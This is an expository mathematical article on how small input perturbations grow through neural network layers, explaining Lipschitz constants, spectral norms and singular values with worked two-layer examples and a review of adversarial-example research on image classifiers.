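# How Input Perturbations Grow Across Neural Network Layers: Lipschitz Constants and the Spectral Norms of Weight Matrices

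## Perturbations, norms, singular values and Lipschitz constants

A neural network turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, into another, such as a score for each kind of object the image might show. It does this in stages called layers. A slight change to the input changes the first layer's output, which changes the second layer's output, and so on. Each layer may shrink or enlarge the change. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can multiply the size of a change in its input. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, this constant is the matrix's spectral norm. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of all the layers together gives the product bound, an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

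Interest in how input perturbations grow goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make a network misclassify it. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that a person could hardly see. In one demonstration AlexNet, an image classifier with a thousand categories, classified every altered image as an ostrich. Many of the altered images were also misclassified by networks with a different design or different training data. The paper named the altered images adversarial examples and proposed measuring a network's stability layer by layer. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, write that this proposal gave the first upper bound they know of on a neural network's Lipschitz constant. Dirksen, Finke and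 colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, write that there is still no rigorous theory of adversarial examples or of defences against them.

### Networks and perturbations

A feedforward network alternates two kinds of operation. The first is an affine map, $x \mapsto Wx + b$, where the weight matrix $W$ and the bias vector $b$ hold numbers that training has set. The second is an activation function $\rho$, which acts on each coordinate separately. The commonest is ReLU, $\rho(t) = \max(0, t)$, which lets positive numbers through and replaces negative ones by zero. With $K$ affine maps the network is

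$$f(x) = W_K\,\rho\big(\cdots \rho(W_2\,\rho(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2)\cdots\big) + b_K .$$

The formula above has no activation after the last affine map, which is the convention Scaman and Virmaux use. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) instead puts an activation after every affine map. Convolutional layers, which slide a small filter across an image, fit the same scheme because a convolution is also multiplication by a matrix, though a very large one with many repeated entries.

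A perturbation $\delta$ is a vector added to the input, so that the network receives $x + \delta$ in place of $x$. Its size is its Euclidean length, $\|\delta\| = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \cdots + \delta_d^2}$. An affine map sends the perturbation to

$$W(x+\delta) + b - (Wx + b) = W\delta ,$$

and so the bias plays no part in how far a single affine map stretches a change. (It does help to decide which ReLU units switch on, and through them it matters a good deal.)

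A faint change to every pixel of an image can have the same Euclidean length as a strong change to one pixel. In a 28 by 28 image with brightness running from 0 to 1, adding 0.01 to all 784 pixels gives a perturbation of length 0.28, as does adding 0.28 to a single pixel. The $\ell^\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any one coordinate, is 0.01 in the first case and 0.28 in the second. Dirksen and colleagues consider this norm especially relevant to images, because a small enough limit on every pixel keeps the whole change invisible. Euclidean length has the better-behaved theory, for reasons that singular values make clear. A guarantee in one norm can be converted into a guarantee in the other, but the result is weaker, because a perturbation with $\ell^\infty$ norm $\varepsilon$ can have Euclidean length up to $\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon$, which is $28\varepsilon$ for the image above.

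A perturbation's effect depends on its direction as well as its length, because a network stretches some directions more than others. Szegedy and colleagues reported the size of their perturbations as a root-mean-square change per pixel, and multiplying by $\sqrt{784} = 28$ converts this to a length. In a small digit classifier with two hidden layers of 100 units, adversarial perturbations with an average length of about 1.6 reduced accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise of length about 2.8 caused no errors.

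### A two-layer example

A network small enough to work out by hand shows most of what happens in large ones. It has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units, two outputs and no biases:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x), \qquad W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the input $x = (1, 1)$, the first matrix gives $(3, 9)$, ReLU leaves both numbers unchanged, and the second matrix gives $(6, 9)$. Adding $\delta = (0.1, 0)$ to the input changes the hidden values to $(3.3, 9.4)$ and the output to $(6.6, 9.4)$. The output moves by $(0.6, 0.4)$, a distance of about 0.72, so the perturbation grows about 7.2 times. A perturbation of the same length in the other coordinate, $(0, 0.1)$, moves the output to $(6, 9.5)$ and grows only 5 times.

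How much a perturbation grows also depends on the input it is added to. At $x = (-1, -1)$ the first matrix gives $(-3, -9)$, ReLU replaces both numbers with zero, and the output is $(0, 0)$. Adding $(0.1, 0)$ to this input changes the hidden values to $(-2.7, -8.6)$, which ReLU also replaces with zeros, so the output does not change. The activation pattern at a given input is the record of which ReLU units are on and which are off. Both units are on at $(1,1)$ and both are off at $(-1,-1)$.

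### The Lipschitz constant, global and local

The Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is the smallest number $L$ such that

$$\|f(x) - f(y)\| \le L\,\|x - y\| \quad \text{for all inputs } x \text{ and } y.$$

Setting $y = x + \delta$ shows that a perturbation $\delta$ of any size, at any starting point $x$, moves the output by at most $L$ times the length of $\delta$. For a function of one variable, $L$ is the steepest slope of any line joining two points of the graph. So $3x$ has Lipschitz constant 3 and ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, while $x^2$ has none because its slope grows without bound.

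Any pair of inputs gives a lower bound on $L$. The first trial above shows that the example network has a Lipschitz constant of at least 7.2. No number of trials can give an upper bound, because an untried pair may give a larger value. Safety guarantees need an upper bound, so most of the theory concerns upper bounds.

The definition above is global because $x$ and $y$ range over all possible inputs, including ones that are not realistic images. A local Lipschitz constant uses the same formula but restricts both points to a stated region, such as a ball around one photograph. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, define it this way for any open region and any choice of norms. The function $x^2$ has no global Lipschitz constant, but its local constant on the interval from $-3$ to $3$ is 6. In the example network, the local constant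 is 0 in the region where both units are off. Where the first unit is on and the second is off, the output is $(6x_1, 0)$ and the local constant is 6. A local constant never exceeds the global one, and it may be far smaller near a particular input.

### Singular values

Take every perturbation of length 1. In two dimensions they form a circle, in three a sphere, and in more dimensions the analogue of a sphere. Multiplication by a matrix $W$ turns the circle into an ellipse and the sphere into an ellipsoid, perhaps a flattened one. The singular values of $W$ are the lengths of the ellipsoid's semi-axes, the distances from its centre to its surface along its axes of symmetry. In symbols, there are perpendicular input directions $v_1, v_2, \ldots$ (the right singular vectors) and perpendicular output directions $u_1, u_2, \ldots$ (the left singular vectors), all of length 1, such that

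$$W v_i = \sigma_i u_i, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \cdots \ge 0 .$$

The longest semi-axis of the ellipsoid has length $\sigma_1$, and no point of the ellipsoid is further than this from the centre, so $\sigma_1$ is the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch any vector. This factor is the spectral norm, $\|W\|$. It is also the exact Lipschitz constant of the affine map $x \mapsto Wx + b$, because the bias cancels when one output is subtracted from another.

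Gilbert Strang's textbook chapter *The Singular Value Decomposition (SVD)* uses $W_1$ as its worked example. The singular values of $W_1$ are $\sqrt{45} \approx 6.71$ and $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, so it maps the unit circle to a long ellipse. Testing the two coordinates one at a time would miss the largest stretch, because $(1, 0)$ goes to $(3, 4)$ and $(0, 1)$ goes to $(0, 5)$, both of length 5. The direction that $W_1$ stretches by a factor of 6.71 lies between the two coordinate directions. $W_2$ stretches the first coordinate by a factor of 2 and leaves the second unchanged, so its spectral norm is 2.

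### Which eigenvalue?

People often describe the spectral norm as "the largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix". This is wrong in general, and it errs in the dangerous direction. An eigenvalue of a square matrix $W$ is a number $\lambda$ for which some non-zero vector satisfies $Wv = \lambda v$. It gives the stretching of a vector whose direction $W$ preserves (or exactly reverses), and the vectors that $W$ stretches most usually turn as well. The correct statement is

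$$\|W\| = \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(W^\top W)},$$

the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $W^\top W$, where $W^\top$ is $W$ with its rows and columns exchanged. The product $W^\top W$ enters because $\|W\delta\|^2 = \delta^\top W^\top W \delta$.

The gap between the two can be total. Consider

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 10 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 100 \end{pmatrix}.$$

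Both eigenvalues of $W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 10 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$ are 0, but the layer does not erase every perturbation, since $W$ stretches $(0, 1)$ tenfold to $(10, 0)$. The most that $W$ can stretch any vector is its spectral norm, the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $W^\top W$. That eigenvalue is 100, so the spectral norm is 10.

Eigenvalues describe the long-run effect of applying the same matrix repeatedly. Applying this $W$ twice gives zero, since $W$ maps $(10, 0)$ to $(0, 0)$. But a feedforward network normally applies each matrix once, then a different one, and there is no reason for the next matrix to cancel this stretching.

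$W_1$ is a milder and more usual case, with eigenvalues 3 and 5 and a spectral norm of 6.71. Strang's chapter proves that the largest singular value is never smaller than the absolute value of any eigenvalue, so the mistaken formula can understate the growth but never overstate it, which makes it invalid as an upper bound. The two formulas agree for symmetric matrices such as $W_2$, which may be why the confusion persists.

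There are two further reasons not to use the eigenvalues of $W$. First, most weight matrices are not square, so they have no eigenvalues. AlexNet's first fully connected layer, for example, takes 9,216 numbers to 4,096. The matrix $W^\top W$ is always square and symmetric, and its eigenvalues are never negative. Second, eigenvalues can be very sensitive to small changes in the matrix. The same chapter gives a 4 by 4 matrix whose eigenvalues are all 0 and whose non-zero singular values are 3, 2 and 1. Changing one corner entry from 0 to 1/60,000 moves the eigenvalues to a distance of 1/10 from zero, which is 6,000 times the size of the change. The singular values 3, 2 and 1 do not change, and the fourth rises from 0 to 1/60,000.

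### From slopes to the Lipschitz constant

For a whole network, the Jacobian $J_f(x)$ takes the place of the weight matrix. It is the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs at the point $x$. For a very small perturbation $\delta$, $f(x + \delta) \approx f(x) + J_f(x)\,\delta$. A ReLU network is affine in any region where its activation pattern stays fixed, so the approximation is exact there. The Jacobian of the example network is $W_2 D W_1$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off.

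The Jacobian gives a second description of the Lipschitz constant:

$$L(f) = \sup_x \|J_f(x)\| ,$$

where the supremum (the least upper limit) runs over the points at which $f$ is differentiable. The argument has two halves. At any such point, a tiny perturbation along the direction that the Jacobian stretches most grows by a factor as close to $\|J_f(x)\|$ as one likes, so $L$ cannot be smaller. Conversely, one can walk in a straight line from $x$ to $y$ and add up the small changes along the way. Each step grows by at most the largest Jacobian norm, and therefore so does the total.

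ReLU has no derivative at zero. However, by Rademacher's theorem, a function with a finite Lipschitz constant is differentiable almost everywhere, meaning that the exceptional points have zero volume, and leaving them out does not change the supremum of the derivative's norm. Dirksen and colleagues give a careful version that also covers local constants, provided the region is convex, so that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Jordan and Dimakis state that the local Lipschitz constant equals this supremum on any open region, but the equality can fail if the region is not convex. For example, the one-variable network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$ equals 0 between 0 and 1 and equals 1 between 2 and 3. Its slope is zero throughout both intervals, but its local Lipschitz constant on their union is 1. This error does not affect their algorithm, which uses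 convex regions.

Deep-learning libraries can still return wrong Jacobians at kinks, because they use backpropagation, an efficient form of the chain rule, and the chain rule is not guaranteed to hold there. Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function as $2x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch sets ReLU's derivative at zero to 0 and so returns a slope of 2 at $x = 0$. Dirksen and colleagues write the identity as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, for which the same convention gives 0, so the computed slope can be too low as well as too high. Such errors are rare. Jordan and Dimakis prove that for almost every setting of a ReLU network's weights and biases, the chain rule at a kink returns either a Jacobian from a neighbouring region or a weighted average of several.

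For a very small network, the formula is a practical way to compute $L$ exactly. The example network has two hidden units, so it has four activation patterns and four Jacobians, and its Lipschitz constant is the largest of their four spectral norms. A network with $n$ hidden units can have up to $2^n$ patterns. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing $L$ exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for every network unless P equals NP. The product bound, by contrast, needs only the largest singular value of each weight matrix.

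## The input direction that a weight matrix stretches most

The formula $\|W\| = \sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(W^\top W)}$ comes out of a small optimisation problem, which also identifies the perturbation that grows most. Since the bias cancels, the problem is to choose a perturbation $\delta$ of length $\varepsilon$ that makes $W\delta$ as long as possible:

$$\text{maximise } \|W\delta\|^2 = \delta^\top W^\top W \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|^2 = \varepsilon^2 .$$

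Squaring the lengths does not change which perturbation is best, and it makes the derivatives simple.

### Derivation with a Lagrange multiplier

The allowed perturbations form a sphere of radius $\varepsilon$. At the best point on the sphere, the gradient of the objective must lie along the radius. If it had a sideways part, sliding a little way along the sphere in that direction would increase the objective. The gradient of $\|\delta\|^2$ is $2\delta$, which also lies along the radius, so at the maximum the first gradient is some multiple $\lambda$ of the second. The Lagrangian expresses this condition in one formula:

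$$\mathcal{L}(\delta, \lambda) = \delta^\top W^\top W \delta - \lambda\,(\|\delta\|^2 - \varepsilon^2).$$

Setting its gradient with respect to $\delta$ to zero gives $2W^\top W\delta - 2\lambda\delta = 0$, or

$$W^\top W \delta = \lambda \delta .$$

This is the equation for an eigenvector of $W^\top W$, and the multiplier $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. Multiplying both sides on the left by $\delta^\top$ gives the value of the objective:

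$$\|W\delta\|^2 = \lambda \|\delta\|^2 = \lambda \varepsilon^2 .$$

Each eigenvalue is therefore the square of the factor by which $W$ stretches its eigenvector. The largest stretch factor is $\sqrt{\lambda_1} = \sigma_1$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue. Among perturbations of length $\varepsilon$, $W$ stretches $\varepsilon v_1$ and $-\varepsilon v_1$ the most, where $v_1$ is the first right singular vector.

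Solving the eigenvector equation gives candidates for the maximum but doesn't prove that a maximum exists. One does exist because the objective is continuous, and a continuous function always attains its largest value on a closed and bounded set such as the sphere.

In practice, a perturbation is usually allowed any length up to $\varepsilon$, but this doesn't change which direction $W$ stretches most. If $\delta$ is shorter than $\varepsilon$ and $W\delta$ is not zero, scaling $\delta$ up to length $\varepsilon$ lengthens $W\delta$ by the same factor, so the perturbation that makes $W\delta$ longest has length $\varepsilon$.

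### The other eigenvectors, and ties

The remaining solutions are not lesser peaks. Start at an eigenvector $v_i$ and tilt it by an angle $\theta$ towards another eigenvector $v_j$, keeping the length at $\varepsilon$. The objective becomes

$$\|W\delta\|^2 = \varepsilon^2\big(\lambda_i + (\lambda_j - \lambda_i)\sin^2\theta\big).$$

Tilting an eigenvector towards one with a larger eigenvalue increases the stretch, and tilting it towards one with a smaller eigenvalue reduces it. An eigenvector whose eigenvalue lies strictly between the largest and the smallest is therefore a saddle point, and one with the smallest eigenvalue is a minimum. If the eigenvalues are all different, the stretch increases in $i-1$ independent directions from $v_i$, so *Convergence Analysis of the Discrete Constrained Saddle Dynamics and Their Momentum Variants* (2026) classes $v_i$ as a saddle of index $i-1$. *Rank-one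 matrix estimation* (2021) finds the same differences between eigenvalues in the curvature of the sphere problem. Every local maximum of this problem is also a global maximum, so it avoids the suboptimal local maxima that can make maximising a convex function very hard.

Two or more eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ may tie for largest. Any nonzero linear combination of their eigenvectors is then an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, so the worst perturbations of a given size form a circle or a higher-dimensional sphere. In the extreme case, $W^\top W = I$. Luo and colleagues show that $W$ then preserves the length of every vector, so all directions are equally bad, with a stretch of 1.

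Exact ties for the largest singular value hardly matter for trained weights. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) assumes that they don't occur, because rounding errors break them. Near-ties are a problem when we need the direction as well as the amount of stretch. For example, the diagonal matrix with entries 1.001 and 1 stretches the first coordinate most. Swapping the two entries changes each by only 0.001 and leaves the spectral norm at 1.001, but it rotates the most-stretched direction by 90 degrees.

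### A proof without calculus

Because $W^\top W$ is symmetric, it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors $v_1, \ldots, v_n$ of length 1. Any perturbation is a combination $\delta = c_1 v_1 + \cdots + c_n v_n$, with $c_1^2 + \cdots + c_n^2 = \|\delta\|^2$. Substituting this into the objective removes all the cross terms and leaves

$$\frac{\|W\delta\|^2}{\|\delta\|^2} = \frac{\delta^\top W^\top W\delta}{\delta^\top\delta} = \sum_{i=1}^n \lambda_i \,\frac{c_i^2}{\|\delta\|^2} .$$

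The ratio in the middle is the Rayleigh quotient of $W^\top W$. The right-hand side is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, since the weights $c_i^2/\|\delta\|^2$ are nonnegative and sum to 1. It therefore cannot exceed the largest eigenvalue, and it equals that eigenvalue only when all the weight is on it.

This argument both finds the maximum and proves that it exists. It also gives the growth of every other perturbation, because each weight is the squared cosine of the angle between $\delta$ and an eigenvector. For example, a perturbation with no component along $v_1$ grows by a factor of at most $\sigma_2$. *The Singular Value Decomposition (SVD)* uses this to define each singular value in turn as the largest stretch among vectors perpendicular to the singular vectors already found.

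### The example matrix

For the first layer of the example network,

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_1^\top W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 25 & 20 \\ 20 & 25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues solve $(25 - \lambda)^2 - 20^2 = 0$, so they are 45 and 5, with eigenvectors $v_1 = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v_2 = (-1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The worst perturbation lies along $v_1$, so it changes both inputs equally and in the same direction, and $W_1$ stretches it by $\sqrt{45} \approx 6.71$. When $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this perturbation is about $(0.071, 0.071)$, and it moves the layer's output before ReLU by about $(0.21, 0.64)$, a distance of 0.67.

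In two dimensions every direction is an angle, so the whole problem fits in one line. For $\delta = \varepsilon(\cos\varphi, \sin\varphi)$,

$$\|W_1\delta\|^2 = \varepsilon^2\,(25 + 20\sin 2\varphi),$$

which is largest at 45 degrees and smallest at 135 degrees.

The eigenvalues of $W_1$ itself are 3 and 5. They are the factors by which $W_1$ stretches its eigenvectors, but neither eigenvector is the direction that $W_1$ stretches most. The Rayleigh quotient gives the squared stretch of each. The eigenvector for 5 is $(0, 1)$, which has half its weight on $v_1$ and half on $v_2$, so its squared stretch is $\tfrac12 \cdot 45 + \tfrac12 \cdot 5 = 25 = 5^2$. The eigenvector for 3 points along $(1, -2)$ and has a tenth of its weight on $v_1$ and the rest on $v_2$, so its squared stretch is $0.1 \cdot 45 + 0.9 \cdot 5 = 9 = 3^2$.

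### From one layer to a whole network

A small perturbation $\delta$ to an input $x$ changes a network's output by approximately $J_f(x)\delta$, so the Jacobian can replace $W$ throughout the derivation. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms*, use this to attack networks that output numbers or images, such as those that colour black-and-white photographs. When the perturbation's Euclidean length is limited to $\varepsilon$, their solution is $\pm\varepsilon$ times the top unit eigenvector of $J_f(x)^\top J_f(x)$. Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, apply the same idea to the Jacobian of a hidden layer, expecting a large disturbance there to change the network's answer.

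When a network has far more inputs than outputs, the worst perturbation can be found from a smaller matrix, $JJ^\top$ instead of $J^\top J$. Each row of the Jacobian is the gradient of one output. Any part of $\delta$ perpendicular to all these gradients has no first-order effect, so the best perturbation is a combination of them, $\delta = J^\top\mu$. If $JJ^\top\mu = \lambda\mu$, then $J^\top J\delta = \lambda\delta$, and the two matrices share their non-zero eigenvalues. In *Training Image Derivatives*, Avrutskiy (2023) studies a network that outputs nine coordinates of a cube from an image of 1,681 pixels, so the worst direction comes from a 9 by 9 matrix instead of a 1,681 by 1,681 one. Avrutskiy's matrix uses gradients of the network's error, which is its output minus the ideal answer, because the output should change when the cube really moves.

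How far the Jacobian can be trusted depends on the activation functions. With smooth ones,

$$f(x + \delta) = f(x) + J_f(x)\delta + \text{terms of order } \|\delta\|^2 .$$

Making the perturbation ten times shorter makes the linear term ten times smaller and the neglected terms about a hundred times smaller. The top singular vector is therefore the worst direction in the limit of very small perturbations, but at any fixed size another direction may be worse. The linear term can also be zero. For example, the function $x^2$ has slope 0 at $x = 0$, but a perturbation $\delta$ still changes its value by $\delta^2$. *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (2018) suggests a higher-order analysis when the Jacobian sends the perturbation to zero.

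A ReLU network is exactly affine where its activation pattern does not change, so there the answer holds for perturbations of finite size. In the example network at $x = (1, 1)$, both units are on and

$$J = W_2 W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J^\top J = \begin{pmatrix} 52 & 20 \\ 20 & 25 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The larger eigenvalue is about 62.6, so the greatest stretch is 7.91, in the direction $(0.88, 0.47)$. This differs from the worst direction for $W_1$ alone because the second layer doubles the first hidden value. The nearest point where a unit switches off is at distance 1 from $(1, 1)$, so the calculation is exact for every perturbation shorter than 1. The other three activation patterns give smaller stretches of 6, 6.40 and 0, so the Lipschitz constant of the whole example network is 7.91, not far above the 7.2 found by trial.

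In real networks the linear regions are small, but the linear approximation can remain good after some units have switched. Roth and colleagues tested this on a seven-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They moved away from test images in random and adversarial directions and measured how far the last hidden layer departed from its linear prediction. A network trained on adversarially perturbed images stayed close to linear up to about the perturbation size used in its training. A normally trained network was much less linear, and the largest singular value of its Jacobian rose as they moved away from the image. For a network like that, the largest singular value at the image itself understates the growth possible nearby. For any network, it is only a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant of a ball around the image.

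### Other ways of measuring size

The eigenvalue answer depends on measuring both input and output by Euclidean length. For other choices the factor is the operator norm

$$\|W\|_{p \to q} = \max_{\|\delta\|_p = 1} \|W\delta\|_q ,$$

where $\|\delta\|_p = (\sum_j |\delta_j|^p)^{1/p}$. The $\ell^1$ norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, and the $\ell^2$ norm is Euclidean length.

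When the $\ell^\infty$ norm measures both input and output changes, each input coordinate can change by up to $\varepsilon$, and the size of the output change is the largest change in any one output. Output $i$ changes by $\sum_j w_{ij}\delta_j$, which is at most $\varepsilon\sum_j |w_{ij}|$ in absolute value. The change reaches this limit when each $\delta_j$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as $w_{ij}$. The maximum stretch factor is therefore the largest sum of absolute values in any row, which for $W_1$ is $4 + 5 = 9$.

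The table gives the rule for each combination of the three norms, as Roth and colleagues list them, with the value for $W_1$.

| Input norm | Output in $\ell^1$ | Output in $\ell^2$ | Output in $\ell^\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell^1$ | largest absolute column sum: 7 | longest column: 5 | largest absolute entry: 5 |
| $\ell^2$ | NP-hard in general: 8.60 | largest singular value: 6.71 | longest row: 6.40 |
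| $\ell^\infty$ | NP-hard in general: 12 | NP-hard in general: 9.49 | largest absolute row sum: 9 |

An $\ell^1$ limit on the input perturbation favours concentrated changes. Balda and colleagues measure the output change in the Euclidean norm and put the entire perturbation into the input whose Jacobian column is longest. For a greyscale image, this means changing a single pixel.

The perturbations with $\ell^\infty$ norm at most 1 fill a cube. A convex function such as $\|W\delta\|_q$ reaches its maximum over this cube at a corner, where every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$. The hard cases in the bottom row are hard because there can be too many corners to check. There are only four for $W_1$, but $2^{784}$ for a 28 by 28 image.

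Hendrickx and Olshevsky (2009), in *Matrix P-norms are NP-hard to approximate if p ≠ 1,2,∞*, prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can find the worst corner of the cube for every matrix unless P equals NP. They take a network of nodes joined by edges and build a matrix with one column per node and one row per edge, placing $+1$ and $-1$ in the columns of the edge's two ends. The signs of a corner's coordinates divide the nodes into two groups, and a row of the product is $\pm 2$ if its edge runs between the groups and 0 if it does not. Finding the worst corner therefore solves the NP-hard maximum-cut problem, which is to divide the nodes so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. They also prove that when input and output use the same $\ell^p$ norm, computing the matrix norm to arbitrary precision is NP-hard for any rational $p$ except $p = 1$ and the Euclidean case, $p =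 2$.

Approximate answers are easier to compute. *Inapproximability of Matrix p→q Norms* (Bhattiprolu, Ghosh and Guruswami, 2018) shows that algorithms can get within a constant factor of the norm when $q \le 2 \le p$, which covers all three hard entries in the table. For $\ell^\infty$ input and Euclidean output, Balda and colleagues use a quicker greedy rule. It takes the columns of the Jacobian from longest to shortest and gives each the sign that makes the running total longer, but it may not find the best corner. Matrices without negative entries, such as $W_1$, are easy because nothing cancels and the best corner has every coordinate equal to $+1$, but trained weight matrices normally have entries of both signs.

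### A single output

If the network has a single scalar output, the Jacobian is one row, $g^\top$, where $g$ is the gradient. Then $J^\top J = gg^\top$ has one non-zero eigenvalue, $\|g\|^2$, with eigenvector $g$. Under an $\ell^2$ limit, the worst perturbation therefore points along the gradient and grows by a factor of $\|g\|$. Under an $\ell^\infty$ limit, the worst perturbation is $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$, which changes every coordinate by the full $\varepsilon$ and moves the output by $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$ to first order. When the output is the training loss, adding this perturbation to the input is a standard attack called the fast gradient sign method.

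In Avrutskiy's cube network, before robust training, the gradient of one output has length 0.71. Adding this gradient to the image changes that output by $0.71^2 \approx 0.5$ to first order, which is more than the output's standard deviation of 0.3 across the data. Individual pixels change by only a few hundredths of the brightness of the cube's brightest face, and the picture looks the same.

### The largest output change and a change of class

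A classifier chooses the class with the highest score, so its answer depends on differences between scores. A perturbation that raises every score equally may change the output a lot without changing the class. Balda and colleagues therefore maximise the output change when attacking regression networks, but for classifiers their objective is the margin, the gap between the score of the predicted class and the next highest score.

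The two problems can be very different, as they are in the example network. At $(1, 1)$ its scores are 6 and 9, so it predicts the second class with a margin of 3. Moving in the direction of greatest stretch, $(0.88, 0.47)$, raises the scores by about 5.3 and 5.9 per unit of length, which widens the margin slightly. Moving the opposite way lowers both scores until they reach zero. The first score never overtakes the second, however long the perturbation in either direction.

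Near $(1, 1)$ the margin is $-2x_1 + 5x_2$, with gradient $(-2, 5)$ of length 5.39. The smallest perturbation that makes the scores equal moves the input against the gradient by $3/5.39 \approx 0.56$, to about $(1.21, 0.48)$. Moving any farther in this direction changes the prediction to the first class. The network stretches this perturbation by a factor of only 3.9, slightly more than the 3.8 for its least-stretched direction.

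Singular vectors explain the gap. Let $c$ be the vector that combines the scores into the quantity of interest, here $(-1, 1)$ for the second score minus the first. The gradient of that quantity is

$$J^\top c = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(c \cdot u_i)\,v_i ,$$

where $u_i$ are the left singular vectors of $J$. The top direction $v_1$ dominates only if $\sigma_1 |c \cdot u_1|$ is much larger than the other terms combined. In the example $u_1$ is about $(0.67, 0.74)$, almost perpendicular to $(-1, 1)$, so the largest singular value contributes very little. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) derives the same condition with an existing prediction error in place of $c$.

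In trained image classifiers, the two directions seem to be closer than in this example. Roth and colleagues compared adversarial perturbations of CIFAR-10 images with the singular vectors of the Jacobian of the last hidden layer. The perturbations aligned strongly with the top singular vectors and progressively less with the lower ones. The formula makes this plausible when a few singular values are much larger than the rest, because the perturbation then aligns mainly with their right singular vectors unless $c$ is nearly perpendicular to their left singular vectors.

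A larger singular value does not guarantee a more damaging perturbation. Khrulkov and Oseledets looked for a single perturbation that would change the predicted class of as many photographs as possible. They stacked a hidden layer's Jacobians for 64 images into one tall matrix and computed the input direction that this matrix stretches most, measuring inputs in the $\ell^\infty$ norm and outputs in the $\ell^{10}$ norm. They tested the resulting perturbation on 50,000 images, changing each pixel value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. For the image classifier VGG-19, the perturbation from a layer with a singular value of 785 changed the predicted class of 60% of the images, while the perturbation from a later layer with a singular value of 3,064 changed 52%.

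They also report that networks with larger singular values tended to be easier to fool. Their figures for VGG-16 and VGG-19 do not fit this well. VGG-16 has larger singular values in all four layers they tabulate for both networks, but its best perturbation changed only 52% of predictions. Comparing raw singular values between layers is also doubtful, because a layer with numerically larger outputs tends to have larger singular values, even if later layers scale those outputs back down.

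## Carrying the bound through activations and layers

The spectral norm of a weight matrix limits how much that matrix can stretch a perturbation. An activation function follows every matrix except the last, so the product bound also needs a limit on how much the activation functions can stretch a perturbation.

### Elementwise activation functions

Let $c$ be the largest slope of an activation function $\rho$, in absolute value. Between two numbers $a$ and $b$ the function cannot change faster than $c$ per unit, so $|\rho(a) - \rho(b)| \le c\,|a - b|$. An elementwise activation applies $\rho$ to each coordinate separately. For two vectors $u$ and $v$,

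$$\|\rho(u) - \rho(v)\|^2 = \sum_i \big(\rho(u_i) - \rho(v_i)\big)^2 \le c^2 \sum_i (u_i - v_i)^2 = c^2\,\|u - v\|^2 .$$

Taking square roots shows that the activation enlarges a change by at most a factor of $c$. No smaller constant works, because a tiny change to one coordinate, where $\rho$ is steepest, can grow by a factor arbitrarily close to $c$. So $c$ is the exact Lipschitz constant. It is also the exact constant in the $\ell^1$ and $\ell^\infty$ norms, since no coordinate's change grows by more than a factor of $c$.

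Luo and colleagues derive the constants for the common activation functions and check them numerically by searching for each function's steepest point. In the table, $s(t)$ is the sigmoid and $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$.

| Activation | Formula | Lipschitz constant | Where it is steepest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0, t)$ | 1 | all $t > 0$ |
| Leaky ReLU | $\max(\alpha t, t)$ | $\max(1, \alpha)$ | $t > 0$ |
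| ELU | $t$ if $t > 0$, otherwise $\alpha(e^t - 1)$ | $\max(1, \alpha)$ | $t > 0$ if $\alpha < 1$ |
| Tanh | $\tanh(t)$ | 1 | $t = 0$ |
| Softplus | $\ln(1 + e^t)$ | 1 | in the limit of large $t$ |
| Sigmoid | $s(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$ | 1/4 | $t = 0$ |
| Swish | $t\,s(t)$ | about 1.10 | $t \approx 2.40$ |
| GELU | $t\,\Phi(t)$ | about 1.13 | $t = \sqrt{2}$ |

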